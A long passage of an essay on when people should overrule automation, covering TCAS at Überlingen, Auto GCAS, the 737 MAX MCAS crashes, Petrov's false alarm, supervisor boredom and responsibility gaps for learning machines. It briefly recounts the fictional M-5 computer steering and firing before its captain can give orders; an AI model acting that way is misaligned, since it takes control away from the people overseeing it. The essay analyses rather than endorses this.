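Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that warns pilots about other aircraft. It sends radio signals to transponders on nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate when each one will be closest. At cruising height, it sounds a traffic warning when that moment is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one pilot gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

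On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were both at 36,000 feet on crossing courses over southern Germany. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reconstructs what happened. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

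The controller had less information than the machine he was in effect overruling. He was working alone and had to use two screens ten feet apart because a late flight needed his help to land elsewhere. Technicians had switched off his visual conflict alert for maintenance. The telephones were out, so a German controller who had seen the danger on his screen couldn't reach him. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was busy at the other screen.

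The controller's order might have worked if the Boeing's crew had also ignored TCAS, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. According to the German investigators, quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, there would also have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The override condition treats each decision separately, so it leaves out the risk that a person who overrules one of two coordinating machines can turn the other's good decision into a bad one.

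Blaming the Tupolev's crew for a reckless override would be unfair, because their flight manual described air traffic control as the most important way to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, although it also told pilots to follow its instructions when the two conflicted. The Boeing crew's manual followed clearer American guidance. According to the FAA account, the investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned.

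*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier warning, a near-collision in January 2001 between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people. A trainee controller gave one crew an instruction that conflicted with TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. The pilots saw each other and missed by about 35 feet. Under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but the international rules didn't cover it. According to MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed them in November 2003 to give TCAS instructions precedence over a controller's.

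The rule was changed because the system issues an instruction only after the controller's normal methods have failed. A pilot who calls the controller to discuss the instruction uses up the time she needs to avoid the other aircraft. According to the German report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the only procedure the system allows after an instruction is to follow it. The pilot still flies and commands the aircraft, but under the rule she must follow the system if the controller contradicts it.

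### The fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force went further and let a machine take the controls. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is designed to stop fighter pilots from flying into the ground when they lose consciousness, become disoriented or fix their attention on something else. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how it works. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a steep climb and then gives control back.

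Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in an F-16. His jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system pulled it up. The instructor could see the danger but could not move the student's controls.

The same condition applies when the machine overrules the human, as it does here. A fighter pilot flying low almost always judges the ground correctly. Suppose she would hit it on one low pass in 100,000, and the system would prevent 98 per cent of those crashes. If a needless climb were as bad as a crash, the system would do more harm than good by interrupting more than about one safe pass in 100,000. A needless climb is usually much less serious than a crash, but it could spoil an attack or cause a collision in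 close formation, and pilots might stop using a system that kept interrupting them.

The designers dealt with this by ranking their requirements. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the developers, explains that it acts at the last instant. By then, a pilot who was going to pull up would normally have done so, and one who hasn't is probably in trouble. Waiting therefore keeps needless climbs rare.

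In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic climbs on 103 flights without a failure. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, since a failure rate above about one in 560 would probably have produced at least one failure. The tests are weaker evidence of how often the system interrupts ordinary flying, because that evidence depends on how many hours pilots fly without needing it.

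Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft from its introduction in late 2014 to about 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably from an earlier date, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes of this type. Both organisations helped build the system and have an interest in its reputation. Still, when a pilot wakes up in a climbing aircraft, the evidence is unusually direct, because it is fairly clear that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed.

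A pilot can override Auto GCAS, but the system doesn't need the pilot's approval to act. If it did, it couldn't save a pilot who had passed out.

Asking the human before automation takes over seems to have advantages when there is time to ask. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do several tasks at once on a computer while an automatic system either offered to take over part of the work or took it without asking. When the aviators could choose, they matched their reliance to the situation better, spent less time checking the automated task, and kept a better understanding of what was going on. This was a laboratory exercise in sharing out work, and it did not test emergencies in which a pilot is seconds from hitting the ground.

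### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software that could move the controls without the pilots' input, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The software, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down if the wings met the air at too steep an angle. Boeing added it because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

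In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch to bring it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to his first officer, and the aircraft then dived into the sea. In March 2019, the same thing began to happen on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the power to the motor MCAS was using, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed.

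Each crew could override the software. The day before the Lion Air crash, a third crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. Three cases are far too few to estimate h, but Boeing was counting on this safeguard, and it worked only once. The company had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds. But it hadn't described MCAS in the manual that the Lion Air pilots used, and the false reading set off other warnings that made the fault harder to identify.

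The crews of the two 737 MAX planes that crashed repeatedly overrode the flight-control software, MCAS, but it kept pushing the nose down again. People sometimes cite the crashes as proof that pilots must always be able to overrule a computer, but Boeing's later changes mainly limited the software's own authority. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and it can't push the nose down further than a pilot can correct by pulling back on the control column. These changes made the pilots' override more useful because they needed it less often and had less to overcome.

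### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he said that the system had rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and that his instructions were to report it. He called headquarters and reported a malfunction instead, and no missiles came.

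Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated that the satellite, the American missile fields and the sun had lined up so that high clouds could reflect light into the satellite's infrared sensor, which was built to detect the glare of missile exhaust. As more clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year and, Petrov believed, had rushed them into service.

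Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert, none of which the computers took into account. He had learned to expect an American attack to be massive, so five missiles made no sense to him as the start of a war. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that he didn't trust the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. He also told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously strong. A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances.

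Even so, he put the odds at 50-50. Whether he was right to act on those odds depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. If the attack was real, his silence would have given Soviet leaders less time to respond, when they had half an hour at most, but a warning wouldn't have stopped the attack. If the alarm was false and he had confirmed it, he might have helped start a nuclear war. Because the second mistake could do so much more harm, a person could reasonably reject the alert even if she thought it was probably true. Soviet planners might have replied that deterrence depends on officers reporting what they see.

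It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. The BBC says a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain if he had passed the alert on. But Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the general staff automatically, since Petrov recalled officers calling him to ask for more information. Forden adds in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Soviet commanders may not have wanted to start a war based on warnings from one new system. Petrov thought that a colleague with a purely military education would have reported an attack.

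Petrov's story is famous because he was right, and an officer who wrongly rejected a real warning would not be celebrated. One case also can't show how often such officers would be right. No test had shown that the satellite system was better than its commander. It had a label that read "highest" but a very short record. Petrov's example supports letting a human override an untested system when the human has other evidence, which is a much narrower lesson than people usually draw from it.

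In November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into the warning computers by mistake. In June 1980, a failed chip made the screens show random numbers of missiles. Forden reports that both times officers checked the raw data from satellites and from radars around the country, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. They could overrule the display without relying on instinct because neither source depended on the faulty computer. The Soviet Union apparently drew a similar conclusion from Petrov's false alarm. It began to use a satellite in a different orbit that could view the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight couldn't cause a false alarm from both angles at once.

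### When the machine can go first

The four systems differ in ways that help to explain where a person should give way.

| System | What it decides | Time available | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Climb or descend | About 35 seconds | Replies from other aircraft's transponders |
| Auto GCAS | Pull up or leave alone | A few seconds | Position, altitude and a terrain map |
| MCAS (before the changes) | Push the nose down or leave alone | Seconds, repeatedly | One angle sensor |
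| Soviet satellite warning | Report a missile launch | Minutes | One type of satellite view |

**The task is narrow.** TCAS and Auto GCAS each deal with one danger, and almost everyone agrees on what a good result is. Neither chooses the destination or decides whether the flight is worth the risk. A narrow task isn't sufficient, since MCAS had one too, but it makes the other conditions easier to check because engineers can list most of the situations in which the system will act. Nobody could have done that for the M-5, which ran a whole starship and had to tell an exercise from a war.

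There is much less reason to make a person give way to a machine if she has time to consult a second source. A pilot with 35 seconds can follow an instruction but can't investigate it, and the Tupolev's crew used some of their time to discuss which instruction to follow. The people who wrote the later rule had more than a year, so they could make the judgement for pilots in advance, more slowly and with better information. Petrov had only minutes, but that was long enough to ask the radar operators what they saw.

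Engineers call the range of conditions in which a system is known to work its "envelope". Auto GCAS had made more than a thousand climbs before the Air Force relied on it, and it acts only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Soviet satellites had probably never met that alignment of sun and clouds. A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform outside its envelope, so a sensible rule would give the machine priority inside the envelope and return the decision to a person outside it. That person needs a way to know when the system has left its envelope, which the officers of the Royal Majesty did not have.

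**Independent sensors.** A single false reading set off MCAS, and a single misread reflection of sunlight set off the Soviet alarm. A second sensor of a different kind would have given each system a conflicting reading, which could have stopped it. TCAS has only part of this protection. It does not depend on the controller's attention or on ground equipment, so it gave good instructions at Überlingen when both had failed. But it does depend on the other aircraft's transponder, and if that transmits a wrong altitude, TCAS and the controller's radar may both be wrong.

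A ship's owner could use these conditions to divide the work between computer and master. A computer that stops the engines when the ship is about to hit a pier has a narrow task and little time, and the owner can test it thoroughly and fit it with two kinds of distance sensor. The master would have little reason to approve each stop. She would have more reason to approve the program's decision on whether to leave port ahead of a storm, because she has all afternoon, the program has data on few such storms, and she may have heard from another captain what the sea is like outside the harbour.

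## Why do people feel useless when a machine does their job better?

Even if a shipping company divides the work sensibly between a docking computer and a captain, the captain may go home feeling that she no longer does anything. She may have less influence over the ship, less respect from her colleagues, or less reason to be aboard. She may also have noticed a problem with the computer. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and people often can't tell which one is bothering them.

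### Captain Dunsel

In "The Ultimate Computer", Kirk is uneasy about the M-5 before it has done any harm. He asks whether he distrusts the machine or is only afraid of losing his position. Then the M-5 wins the surprise drill without him, and Wesley calls him Captain Dunsel in front of his crew. TrekCore records that the navigator winces and that McCoy, the ship's doctor, asks what the word means. Kirk later quotes a line of poetry whose speaker wants only "a tall ship" and a star to steer by, and talks about how it feels when a ship is yours.

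Kirk has lost control, because the M-5 steers and fires before he can give an order. He has lost standing, because a fellow commander mocked him in front of his crew. He is also losing his purpose. The M-5 has already left him out of a landing party as non-essential, and if his ship fights better without him, he has to wonder what he is there for. Unlike these three losses, his distrust of the M-5 is a belief about the machine, and it can turn out to be wrong.

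People can lose control, standing or purpose without losing the others. A training-ship captain who lets the cadets steer gives up some control but keeps her standing and purpose. If a port replaces its harbour pilots with a computer and gives one of them a well-paid committee seat with no duties, he keeps his standing but loses his purpose.

Kirk could have asked himself what would change his mind about the M-5. If he was worried that it couldn't tell a drill from a war, a good test of that should have reassured him. If he would have been just as unhappy after ten faultless years, something else was bothering him. McCoy tells him that everyone is sorry for "the other guy" who loses his job to a machine, but that it's different when the job is your own. Kirk could have had both concerns, and his motives don't affect whether the M-5 is safe. A company may put a captain's objection to a new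 computer down to hurt pride, and it may be right that her pride is hurt, but she probably also knows more than anyone else about how that ship behaves.

### Measuring the feeling of control

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an outcome by one's own action, as when an officer turns the wheel and sees the bow swing. Psychologists can ask people to rate it, but people may report what they think they ought to feel. Many researchers therefore also measure it indirectly, using an effect called intentional binding that Patrick Haggard and colleagues described in 2002. In a typical experiment, a person presses a button, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the gap. People tend to judge the gap shorter when they pressed the button on purpose, and researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

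Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Their 13 participants came from a French aerospace laboratory and had no particular expertise in flying, although the study often comes up in discussions of pilots. The participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to change its heading when another aircraft appeared in its path. At each higher level of automation, the autopilot took over one more step.

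| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Third | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Highest | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later to show whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay each time. After nine trials at one level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell and the time estimates grew longer with each step that the autopilot took over.

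The lower ratings are hardly surprising, since people who did less said that they had done less. The time estimates are more interesting because participants at the three lower levels all pressed the same button and judged the same delays, and differed only in what they had done beforehand. An officer who presses "accept" on a course the computer chose may therefore feel less like its author than one who worked it out herself before pressing the same button. But the effect was absent at the shortest delay, and the experiment did not test whether people who felt less in control also supervised worse.

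Researchers also disagree about what the time estimates measure. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements, and outside events that involved no movement. People gave shorter estimates for both kinds of movement than for the outside event, but their estimates were no shorter for voluntary movements than for passive ones. Kong and colleagues conclude that the shortening comes from how people combine information from their senses and predict what will happen next, and has nothing to do with intention.

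Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed up a virtual-reality experiment in which people judged the gap between a button press and its effect to be equally short whether they pressed the button or watched a virtual hand press it. In Wiesing and Zimmermann's first experiment, 26 people estimated gaps that actually averaged 467 milliseconds. Their estimates averaged 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 335 when a virtual hand pressed it, and 308 when the button moved by itself. Two further attempts also failed to reproduce the earlier result.

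If Kong and colleagues are right, their finding could explain why Berberian's participants gave the longest estimates when they didn't press the button. It doesn't explain as well why the estimates differed among the three levels at which everyone pressed it. Perhaps people who had chosen the heading themselves were better at predicting the result. The direct ratings don't depend on this dispute, so they are safer evidence that people feel less in control when the autopilot does more.

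Automation can raise even people's direct ratings of how much in control they feel. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had 60 people follow a moving target with a joystick. The participants weren't told that a computer was reducing their errors by a fixed percentage. They felt more in control when the computer removed a third of the error than when it gave no help, and their sense of control began to decline only when it removed more than 90 per cent. When the joystick did nothing and the cursor followed the target by itself, they felt less in control than they had without any help.

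Ueda's participants moved the joystick constantly and saw the cursor go roughly where they wanted, while Berberian's could see which steps the autopilot had taken over from them. People seem to feel in control when they are busy and the result matches their aim, even if they contributed little to it. Ueda and colleagues suggest that letting operators contribute a little may be enough to preserve their feeling of control. A shipbuilder could use this to keep an officer content while the ship almost steers itself, but the officer would then overestimate how much she was contributing and might not notice when her steering no longer had any effect.

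A commander's sense of agency is also unusual because she has always acted through other people. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. Long before the M-5 came aboard, Kirk presumably felt less agency over the ship's steering than he would have at the controls himself. This didn't make him feel useless, since he still chose where the ship went. In another experiment in the review, people felt more agency when they had more options and least when they had only one. An officer might therefore feel more involved if a program let her choose from three safe courses instead of giving her one to accept, and the ship would lose little if the three were about equally good.

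### Bored supervisors

A supervisor can keep all her authority and still have almost nothing to do. Operators of the Predator, an armed American drone, could work shifts of up to 12 hours, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. Lawrence Spinetta, a former Predator squadron commander, told MIT News that a mission might consist of watching one suspected hiding place for days, weeks or even months, and that attention to detail could "go out the window" when operators got bored.

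In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) reproduced some of this boredom in a simulation. Participants supervised several drones for four hours and had to do something only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Some read a book, looked at their phones or got up for a snack.

The participant with the best score also paid the most attention. But the second-best scored only 1 per cent lower and was distracted for almost a third of the session, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. The second-best participant looked back at the screen just often enough to help when the automation required it. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. This may work less well on a real ship. Someone who has to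 do something every 20 minutes can learn when to look up, but an officer can't learn when to check a satellite receiver that fails once in three years.

Boredom also led people to do unnecessary work. MIT News reports that the simulation required human input 5 per cent of the time, but most participants spent 11 per cent of the time interacting with it. Over four hours, that is about 26 minutes of activity when 12 would have been enough. Mary Cummings, who led the research, thinks some busywork may keep an operator alert. Updating the log or studying the chart in the extra time does no harm, but an officer who adjusts the course just to have something to do may replace good decisions with worse ones.

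A disengaged supervisor is also a weaker safeguard. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory that an overseer needs power, knowledge, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. An officer who believes that nothing she does matters may not pay attention, even if she is well trained and has working controls.

One way to counter an officer's boredom is to interrupt her with alerts. Cummings (2013), in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, had people complete two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted for much of the session, but perhaps not for those who could concentrate for long periods. A company that gave every officer the same alerts might therefore disturb those who concentrate best.

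### Going back to work without AI

People who use AI for only part of their work may find the rest of it duller. Wu and colleagues ran four studies in which more than 3,500 people wrote emails, performance reviews and other office texts with or without generative AI, then did a different task without it. They summarise the results for managers in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. The AI improved the work, but when people who had used it switched to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (how much they wanted to do the work for its own sake) fell by an average of 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who had worked without AI throughout.

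People felt less in control while they worked with the AI. When they then worked alone, they regained their sense of control but not their motivation, and they enjoyed the work less. Giving an officer back the wheel for an hour may therefore restore her sense of control without making the hour interesting. Wu and colleagues suggest that the AI had removed the most demanding part of the first task, which was also the most absorbing, so the next task seemed dull by comparison.

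The effect is modest. If people had rated their motivation at 5 on a seven-point scale, an 11 per cent drop would take them to about 4.5. The warning that such drops may eventually lead to burnout is a prediction, since the studies measured only how people felt as they moved from one task to the next, and the feeling may pass within hours. The studies also did not test people who had spent twenty years becoming good at the work the machine did better.

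### Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol retired in 2019 after 24 years as a professional Go player, three years after he lost to AlphaGo. He explained that even if he became the best player through frantic effort, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", according to The Next Web's *World champion Go player retires* (2019). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* has since reported a human victory, but one series doesn't make humans the stronger players again.

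Lee Sedol's words in 2019 are about status, since being the best human player no longer meant being the best. His later remarks suggest that he had also lost a purpose. *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, a Korean newspaper interview by 연 (2026), presents AI's effect on the meaning of being a professional player as a large part of his reason for retiring. At a discussion with Demis Hassabis, whose company built AlphaGo, he said he used to take pride in playing creatively, but after the match he felt he had been a frog in a well, a Korean expression for someone who mistakes a small world for the whole one (경향신문's *이세돌 “AI에 생각 주도권 뺏겨선 안 돼* (2026)).

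Even Lee Sedol's one victory over AlphaGo seems to have been an odd kind of success, because he won by giving up the style of play he had been proud of. He told an audience in March 2026 that he had played the game's most famous move only to trigger a bug, and that he would never have played it against a person. *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어* (김, 2026) reports that he called it the only time he had knowingly played against his own beliefs about Go.

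At the same event, Lee said that he could no longer question the moves AI plays, but also that AI was leading people past their limits. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* describes a demonstration that month in which he talked to a set of AI agents and they built a playable Go program in about 20 minutes. "Today I basically did nothing technically", he said, delighted, and imagined what would happen if anyone could do the same.

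A professional programmer might have meant those words as a complaint, but Lee Sedol had never taken pride in writing code, and he had tried to build software with AI before and failed. He also decided what the program was for and suggested smaller boards for beginners. The agents did work he couldn't do, toward a goal he had chosen, whereas AlphaGo had outperformed him at the one thing he had spent his life on. Similarly, a ship's captain who hates paperwork may welcome a program that fills in customs forms but resent a docking computer from the same company.

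He is only one person, looking back after ten years, and he made several of these remarks at events run by companies with an interest in optimism about AI. An AI startup organised the demonstration, and Google hosted the discussion with Hassabis. Even at Google's event, he warned that people must not lose the initiative in thinking to AI.

Less famous people report relief too. Research cited in *Dual pathways of generative AI use* found that working with AI eased employees' workload and let them take on further responsibilities. One participant in Faas and colleagues' study felt less lonely when checking an AI system's work and safer in making decisions, because the responsibility was shared. That is good for the person's peace of mind, but someone who feels that the machine shares the blame may check its work less carefully.

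Lee Sedol also told The Korea Herald that "the human game can continue", because a player's moves carry personality and emotion. He is probably right about Go, because people play and watch it for its own sake. But a ship's passengers want to arrive, and few would accept a rougher docking because it expressed the captain's personality. Being outperformed therefore threatens a captain's purpose more than a Go player's, unless part of her job is still worth doing after the computer takes over docking.

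### Giving a supervisor a real role

Faas and colleagues studied what such a role might look like for people who check an AI system's decisions. They asked 12 people with marking experience, half from computer science and half from psychology, to oversee an AI system that graded student tests, and told the participants that university rules required a human to check the marks. Each person had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

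Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they couldn't finish and that the AI was saving them no work. Some said they felt useless, lazy, bored or tired. One participant instead looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better time than the others. Another looked for marks the AI had given too generously, and felt bad about taking them away. They all had the same authority over the same system, so authority alone didn't make the work feel worthwhile. It seems to have mattered whether they could see someone who would benefit from their checking.

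This was a short exercise with few people, and none of them had lost a job to the system. But the results fit SMART, an established model of work design in which good work is stimulating, lets people develop mastery, gives them autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. Faas and colleagues turn this into 12 considerations for overseers' screens, with examples from the participants' drawn designs. A screen could collect the borderline fails in one place. It could sort the answers by the AI's uncertainty, so that the overseer starts, as one participant put it, "where they need me most". It could also show how a correction changes the overall results and leave out the "accept" button beside each answer, which can lead people to mark everything again.

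Some of these ideas may make people worse at checking the machine. Several participants wanted the AI to behave like a colleague they could talk to, and Faas and colleagues warn that this could make people more biased. Sorting decisions by uncertainty also fails when the machine is confident but wrong, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot in effect was for 34 hours, so an overseer should also see a random sample of confident decisions. The participants only drew these screens on paper, and nobody has yet shown that people who use them are happier or catch more errors.

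Other research suggests that people need to take part early and have some say. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* finds that writers who were passive in the early creative stages could be less satisfied and produce worse work, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out. The same may be true of experienced captains. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found their work more meaningful when they worked with the AI directly, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. Accountability may make work more satisfying because people who answer for a result know that their work counts. An officer who answers for decisions she can't influence would presumably feel that hers doesn't.

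A shipping company could apply this to its night watch. The officer could decide at the start of the watch how much room the program must leave around fishing boats, instead of approving 100 course changes. During the watch, the program would show her the five crossings where its confidence was lowest and a few where it was high, and she would choose how to investigate them. In the morning, she would see what the other vessels had done. She would spend less time approving decisions and more time thinking, and she would learn something about the program's weaknesses.

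### A role kept to spare feelings

Suppose the company finds that its officers' approvals never improve a decision, but keeps the "accept" button because removing it would hurt the officers' feelings. This might work for a while. Ueda's participants felt in control when a computer removed most of their errors, but they didn't know about the computer. An officer who reads the company's accident statistics will eventually work out that her button makes no difference. She would then be in the same position as Captain Dunsel, even though she still has a button. Some of Faas's participants felt useless even though they could actually change the marks.

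If the button does have an effect, she will probably spoil more decisions than she improves, as the results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. The company would then be accepting worse decisions for the sake of her feelings. It can avoid this by secretly ignoring her, but then it is deceiving her, and she may believe that she is protecting the ship when nobody is.

It would be more honest to give her something she values and say what it costs, without pretending that she docks better than the computer. A company might let its captain dock by hand once a month in calm weather, partly to keep her in practice and partly because she loves doing it. In the earlier example, this cost €6,000 a year. An owner can reasonably decide that an experienced captain's enjoyment of her work is worth some of that money, just as he might pay for a better cabin.

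The company could also ask what would go differently if the captain stayed at home. Spock tells Kirk that a starship runs on loyalty to one man, but this would be kind rather than true if the crew worked just as well for the M-5. On a real ship, the captain may settle a quarrel in the engine room, notice that an officer is too tired to stand watch, or refuse to sail because the cargo is badly stowed. She needs a different job if nothing would change without her, but if she does these things, she already has a job, and the company could give her more time for it by taking away the button.

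## Who is responsible when the machine decides?

Suppose a docking computer brings a ship in too fast, and the ship hits a pier and injures a dockworker. People who ask who is responsible may want to know what caused the injury, who is to blame, who has to explain it, or who has to pay. Each question can have a different answer. A faulty distance sensor caused the injury. The technician who signed for a sensor check he never did is to blame. The ship's master has to explain to the port what happened, even if she did nothing wrong, and the shipowner's insurer pays the hospital bill. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and liability is its legal form.

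Someone can owe compensation for a harm without being to blame for it. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) gives the example of a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate. The company is responsible for the harm and may owe those patients compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug is valuable and hallucinations are as rare as they ought to be.

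Most of the philosophical dispute about AI concerns blame. A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible for it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. An operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it, and by using it as instructed she accepts responsibility for the results. She is responsible if she burns her house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because she had no reason to guard against that.

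A machine that learns while it works does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. Nobody in the building gave a command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The manufacturer also could not have prevented all such errors, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some.

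Adding a supervisor doesn't solve the problem. Like Bainbridge, Matthias thinks a person can't properly supervise a machine that knows more or works faster than she does. A clinic could ask an expert to confirm every result from a program that detects cancer cells, but engineers designed the program for places that have no such expert. Similarly, if a shipping company buys a navigation program because it makes better decisions than the company's captains, those captains can't properly check its decisions.

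Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom a court should try if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could choose the wrong target, and they can't predict what a learning machine will do, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft took a risk, like an officer who fires artillery that may miss. But a shell doesn't choose where it lands, and Sparrow thinks that the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer.

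Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers, operators and commanders of a learning machine lack enough control over what it does and can't foresee it.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

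Matthias believes that society can't do without learning machines and must find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, because that is the least an army owes its enemies. He concludes that it would be wrong to use weapons if no one can answer for the deaths they cause, though he did not think this was yet true of the weapons of 2007.

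### Did anyone have enough control?

People can foresee a kind of accident without predicting any particular one. If tests show that a docking computer hits a pier once in 10,000 dockings, the owner can't say which docking will go wrong, but she knows that some will. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but people are often to blame for risks they knew only as probabilities. A drunk driver who kills someone can't excuse himself by saying that most drunk drivers get home safely.

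Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices but can't fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller reply that when child soldiers kill, the adults who armed them are clearly responsible. Similarly, an adult who gives a learner the car keys and lets her drive alone is negligent, even if she can almost drive. Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) makes a related argument that commanders have control over the harm an autonomous weapon causes, since they decide whether to use it.

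These replies work well when the machine is untested or worse than the people it replaces, but less well when it is better. Suppose a thoroughly tested docking computer has a third as many accidents as human captains. The owner who installs it controls whether the ship uses it and foresees that it will sometimes fail, but she is right to install it. When it hits a pier, she is responsible for having chosen it but not to blame, because every alternative was worse. So when a machine outperforms its commander, there may be nobody to blame for an accident even if the premise about control is false.

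### Could the machine answer for itself?

Sparrow considers how an army might punish a robot, such as by withholding any wages it earned, locking it up or destroying it. He thinks none of this would count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in such a way that people who punished it and later found it innocent would feel they had wronged it. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

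In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap because holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machine. A port could, for example, ban the docking computer until its makers have corrected it. The ban would protect the next dockworker, but a port would do the same with a faulty crane, and the injured man would still have nobody who could admit to having wronged him.

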